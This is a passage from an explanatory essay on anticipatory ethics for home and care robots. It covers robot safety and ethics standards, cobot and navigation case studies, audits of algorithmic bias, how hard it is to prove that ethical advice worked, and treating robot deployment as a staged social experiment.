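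The town has good reason to keep its decision reversible, because it may be wrong and its residents' values may change. It could hire the robots for a year instead of buying them, keep the carers on, and hold a second vote once residents know what the robots are like. If it dismissed the carers in the first month, the second vote would be a choice between robots and no carers, so even a large majority for the robots would show very little about whether residents preferred them to the carers.

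## Does anticipatory ethics change the robots that get built?

An ethical finding can change a robot through a customer's contract, a design requirement that engineers adopt themselves, a technical standard, or a law. For example, a town that hires care robots for a year might require the supplier to keep the video link off unless a resident turns it on. If the supplier makes only one model, other customers may get the change too. An ethical finding can also persuade a company not to build a robot. But well-documented cases in which an ethicist's advice changed a robot on sale are hard to find.

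### What the standards require

The list of 15 ethical hazards that Winfield described in 2015 became part of a British standard, BS 8611, the following year. In March 2023, the standards body BSI replaced the first edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), with the current one, *BS 8611:2023* (2023). The current edition covers psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones, over a robot's whole life. A company using it for a humanoid with a remote operator might recognize that residents don't know when someone is watching, add a warning light, and check that residents understand it. But BS 8611 is guidance, so a manufacturer can ignore it unless a buyer's contract requires it.

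IEEE 7000-2021, which the engineering association IEEE (2021) lists as an active standard, offers a process for any kind of system in which engineers link each ethical requirement to the value behind it and to the part of the design that meets it. If someone later proposes removing a robot's warning light to save money, engineers can see from the record that this would harm privacy. The process became an international standard in November 2022, but according to ISO (2022) it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to respect values such as fairness and privacy, so a company could follow every step and still not know how much of a room the robot's camera should blur.

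Physical safety has a stronger standard, ISO 13482. The published edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*, dates from 2014, and ISO marked it for revision in July 2021. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, will also cover commercial service robots. ISO registered the final draft in July 2025, and it was still awaiting approval in June 2026. Companies began taking orders for household humanoids before the revision was finished.

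The European draft of the ISO standard is linked to EU machinery law. Once the European Commission formally cites a standard under such a law, authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies therefore have a stronger legal reason to act on a finding that a robot's arm could crush a hand than on a finding that a lonely resident may mistake the robot for a friend.

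### Three attempts to influence robot makers

Robotics4EU sent citizens' opinions directly to manufacturers. Robohub's *Have a say on these robotics solutions before they enter the market!* (2022) invited people to take a "citizens' audit", an online survey about robots that were in development or had just gone on sale, including one that takes throat swabs and a humanoid that assists medical staff. The organisers promised that the companies would use the answers to develop the robots further.

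CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, later described the project's results in *Ethical innovation could turn scepticism into acceptance in robotics*, but named no robot that a company had changed. Companies may have made changes without announcing them. The project also produced RoboCompass, an online tool in which developers tick off risks and the steps they have taken to reduce them. The ticked boxes show which risks a developer considered, but not whether the robot is safer as a result.

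De Pagter worked as an ethicist and social scientist on a project about collaborative robots, or cobots, robotic arms designed to work beside people. Industrial robots normally stand behind safety fences. According to The Robot Report, the revision of their safety standard, ISO 10218, took nearly eight years, and the standard now includes requirements for collaborative uses. De Pagter's colleagues wanted people without technical training to use cobots, so they developed simpler programming tools and reconsidered how to apply safety rules outside factories. They also ran sessions in a makerspace, a shared workshop with equipment such as 3D printers.

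These changes came from the project's own goals, most of which the partners had set before de Pagter joined. He found that raising problems that had not yet appeared was mostly out of place, because the team was looking for ways to meet its objectives. He also thought ethicists usually lack the technical knowledge to predict what engineers will do next. Discussions about what it meant to "democratize" robots were more productive, but he did not report that they changed any feature of the cobot.

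Being there did let De Pagter see uses for the robot arm that a forecaster might have missed. One person wanted to program it to give neck massages, which raises safety questions that an analyst of factory robots would have little reason to ask. De Pagter hoped such experience would make forecasts better informed. He also accepted that when a company is about to release something that threatens basic rights on a large scale, ethicists may do more good by confronting it from outside.

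Landuyt, an engineering student at Delft University of Technology, worked on software to steer a Tiago robot around people, in a case study at a commercial robotics company (*From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, 2026). Landuyt argues that engineers often want to respect the values of care but lack tools for turning them into specifications. In interviews, 19 engineers and caregivers interpreted the same values differently, so Landuyt drew up a hierarchy that translates each value into technical constraints.

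An invented example shows how a number in the software can contain a moral decision. Suppose the software scores possible paths and chooses the one with the lowest score. It adds one point for each second of travel, and *w* points for each metre by which the robot comes closer to a person than 1.2 metres. One path takes 10 seconds but passes 0.4 metres from a resident. Another takes 14 seconds and keeps its distance. The robot takes the second path only if:

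10 + 0.8*w* > 14, so *w* > 5

An engineer who sets *w* to 3 has decided, perhaps without noticing, that saving four seconds matters more than the resident's personal space. Landuyt wanted engineers to document such trade-offs as ethical decisions. When 20 care receivers, caregivers and managers evaluated the robot's behaviour, they judged the same movements differently depending on the care setting, so one value of *w* is unlikely to suit every home.

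The participating engineers said Landuyt's tools helped them organise what they already knew. This is evidence that ethics can affect how engineers write software, but it comes from one company and does not show whether residents received better care. Better tools also won't help if a company has a commercial reason to ignore a value. For example, a company could sell a robot that keeps its distance from people in a corridor but sends video of all of them to the manufacturer.

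### What researchers learned by putting robots in public

Some problems become obvious only when a robot leaves the laboratory. For *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public*, Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) collected lessons from their own trials, which add up to 42 years of experience, and then interviewed six other experts. The checklist's 48 topics are arranged by stage (before, during or after a trial) and by whether they concern the robot, the people or the public place. Its advice includes visiting the site at the time of day when the robot will run, testing the Wi-Fi in several spots, and looking for gutters and textured paving that might stop the robot. It also recommends giving passers-by a way to contact the team, for instance to have their data removed.

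One of the researchers used the checklist for a trial in a university rotunda. It helped her anticipate the building managers' concerns and prepare instructions for the robot's handlers. But the rotunda was busier than expected, so the robot moved more than it had in tests and one of its motors overheated. An ethicist writing scenarios about robots in public would be unlikely to think of an overheating motor, but the next team can add it to the checklist and test for it.

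There is little evidence that the checklist works beyond the experts' opinions and one developer's own trial. The checklist also mostly covers how to run a trial well, so a team could complete every item without asking whether the people in the rotunda wanted a robot there.

### Did early warnings reduce algorithmic bias?

Lazar's example of successful anticipatory ethics comes from software. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he argued that machine-learning systems have caused less discrimination than someone familiar with the research might have feared. He gave much of the credit to researchers who showed that careless use would produce biased decisions, proposed ways to reduce the bias, and opposed the release of systems that nobody could fix.

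This is plausible, but Lazar didn't estimate how much discrimination there would have been without the warnings. The early fears may have been exaggerated, or existing discrimination laws may have deterred companies. Some of the harm may also be hidden, because people whose loan applications are rejected by software may never learn why. And the harm was sometimes large. In a Dutch scandal where officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, the tax authority used software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

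Much of the influential research also examined products already on sale. Lazar allowed for this by saying that researchers had intervened beforehand "(or at least early)". In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The next year, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported that the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group.

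This is better evidence than Lazar's general claim because it includes a comparison with untested companies. The three companies might have improved anyway, but the public criticism probably helped. However, this evidence supports testing products and naming their makers more than it supports forecasting.

### Why success is hard to prove

Suppose a company adds a warning light to its home robot on an ethicist's advice. During the next year, no operator misuses the video link in any of 300 homes. The light may have deterred misuse. But if misuse would have occurred in only one home in 1,000 each year without the light, the chance of seeing none in 300 homes is:

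0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

The company would probably have had a clean record even if the light did nothing. If the light halves the rate of misuse, the company would need about 47,000 homes with the light and another 47,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard.

Researchers could instead study something more common by giving the light to half the homes, chosen at random, and asking residents at various times whether an operator is watching. If residents with the light answer correctly much more often than those without it, the light does what its designers intended, though it may not prevent misuse. Researchers could test ethical advice in a similar way by randomly assigning some design teams to work with an ethicist. Assessors who didn't know which teams had received advice would then compare the designs.

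Few companies have enough teams for that, but any team could save its design before consulting an ethicist and then record each change and the reason for it. The record would also include robots the company decided not to build, which leave no product to study. It would not prove that the changes made people better off. In *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics*, Moon, Cunha and colleagues list progress indicators among the field's urgent needs and call for a system for reporting irresponsible incidents. Without these, a company has little basis for saying what its ethics meetings achieved.

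### Treating the first robots as an experiment

The main alternative to forecasting is to treat a technology's introduction as a social experiment. Van de Poel (2015) argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that surprises are likely no matter how carefully people try to anticipate them, so releasing an unfamiliar technology is an experiment even if no one plans it as one.

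In medical research, participants normally give informed consent. Van de Poel thinks this rule doesn't transfer well to technology. It may be impossible to identify everyone affected, and nobody can inform them of risks that are still unknown. Requiring everyone's consent would also let one person block something that benefits many others. He therefore derived sixteen conditions from four principles of medical ethics, three more than in the version Brey summarised. The examples in the table illustrate how the conditions could apply to a home-robot trial.

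| Principle | What the conditions require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first, monitor and contain risks, expand deliberately, stay able to change or stop, and preserve society's ability to cope with surprises | The care agency keeps its human carers so that clients still have help if it withdraws the robots |
| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits, and make clear who is responsible for what | The contract names the person who can stop the trial |
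| Respect autonomy | Inform people, obtain approval from democratically legitimate bodies, and let participants influence the trial and leave it | A resident can send the robot back without losing her care |
| Be fair | Protect vulnerable people, share risks and benefits fairly, and reverse harm or compensate for it | The company does not test new software first on people with dementia |

Mollen (2025) argues in *Prototype Ethics* that trials in real use show how a system performs in its intended setting, what rules an organisation needs to use it well, and which social effects develop over time. His chapter is mainly about language models, but a trial of a home robot could show whether a family forgets after a month that an operator may be watching, a question that a forecaster can raise but not answer.

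The people who provide this knowledge also bear the risk, and some never agreed to take part. Mollen compares tests in different places. When Amazon tested the robot Digit in its warehouses, it could in principle identify every worker involved. Dutch police who tested sensors in a street full of bars could not easily identify everyone who walked past. A home falls in between, because the robot company knows its customer but may not know the plumber or a grandchild's friends. The company cannot ask people it doesn't know for consent, and it may be unable to compensate them later.

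Even when researchers know whom a trial will affect, those people may not be free to refuse. A warehouse worker may fear that refusing will put her job at risk, and a person who lives in a test home may have to move out to leave the experiment. The EU's AI Act requires informed consent for some real-world tests of high-risk AI systems. But Mollen argues in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology* that researchers' responsibilities to the public often remain unaddressed and unregulated. A university may need an ethics committee's approval for a trial that a company could run without it.

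The political scientists Peter Hatemi and Rose McDermott, whom Mollen quotes, reply that technology also makes it easier to ask for consent: "If one can manipulate millions, then one can consent millions." A home robot could tell each visitor what it records and switch off its cameras if anyone objects. This would protect visitors, but the company would learn less about how the robot behaves in a house full of people.

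A trial also helps only if someone can act on the results. Mollen notes that an organisation that pays to use a language model often can't change the model when a test reveals a problem. A care home that rents a robot may be in the same position. It can return the robot, but only the manufacturer can change the software.

### Combining the two in a staged release

In a staged release, a company uses forecasts to decide whom to expose to the robot first, what to measure and when to stop. It then uses the results of each stage to correct the forecasts. This partly solves the Collingridge dilemma, because the company learns from real use while the robot is still practical to change.

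The size of each stage determines how much the company can learn about serious accidents. If none occur in *n* homes, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. The stages below are an example.

| Stage | Homes | Who takes part | Highest plausible accident rate if none occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | Healthy adults who live alone | 10% |
| Second | 300 | Families with regular visitors | 1% |
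| Third | 3,000 | A wider public, including people with dementia who have extra protection | 0.1% |

A trial in thirty homes without an accident would be poor evidence that a robot is safe. The company therefore has to anticipate severe harms, such as a crushed hand, and limit the robot's force before the first stage. It can use the trial to learn about problems that are easier to reverse, such as an annoying voice or a confusing warning light. Results from one stage also may not apply to the next, because a person with dementia may not understand a warning light that healthy adults understood.

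The company should set its stopping rules before the trial, and preferably give an outsider the power to enforce them. Otherwise, managers who have already hired hundreds of operators may find reasons to continue. Tau's cleaning service in San Francisco has some features of an early stage, since Tau limits the number of homes and customers can stop hiring the robot. To meet van de Poel's conditions, the service would also need approval from a democratically legitimate body and a clear division of responsibility for monitoring and stopping the trial.

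New software may require the company to return to an earlier stage. Moon and colleagues treat updates as a separate phase of a robot's life, in which someone must be accountable for the changes. Suppose an update lets the robots in all 3,000 homes work without an operator. The earlier stages tested robots that an operator could take over from, so they provide little evidence of what the new version will do alone. The company could install the update in 30 volunteers' homes first and leave the older version running in the rest.
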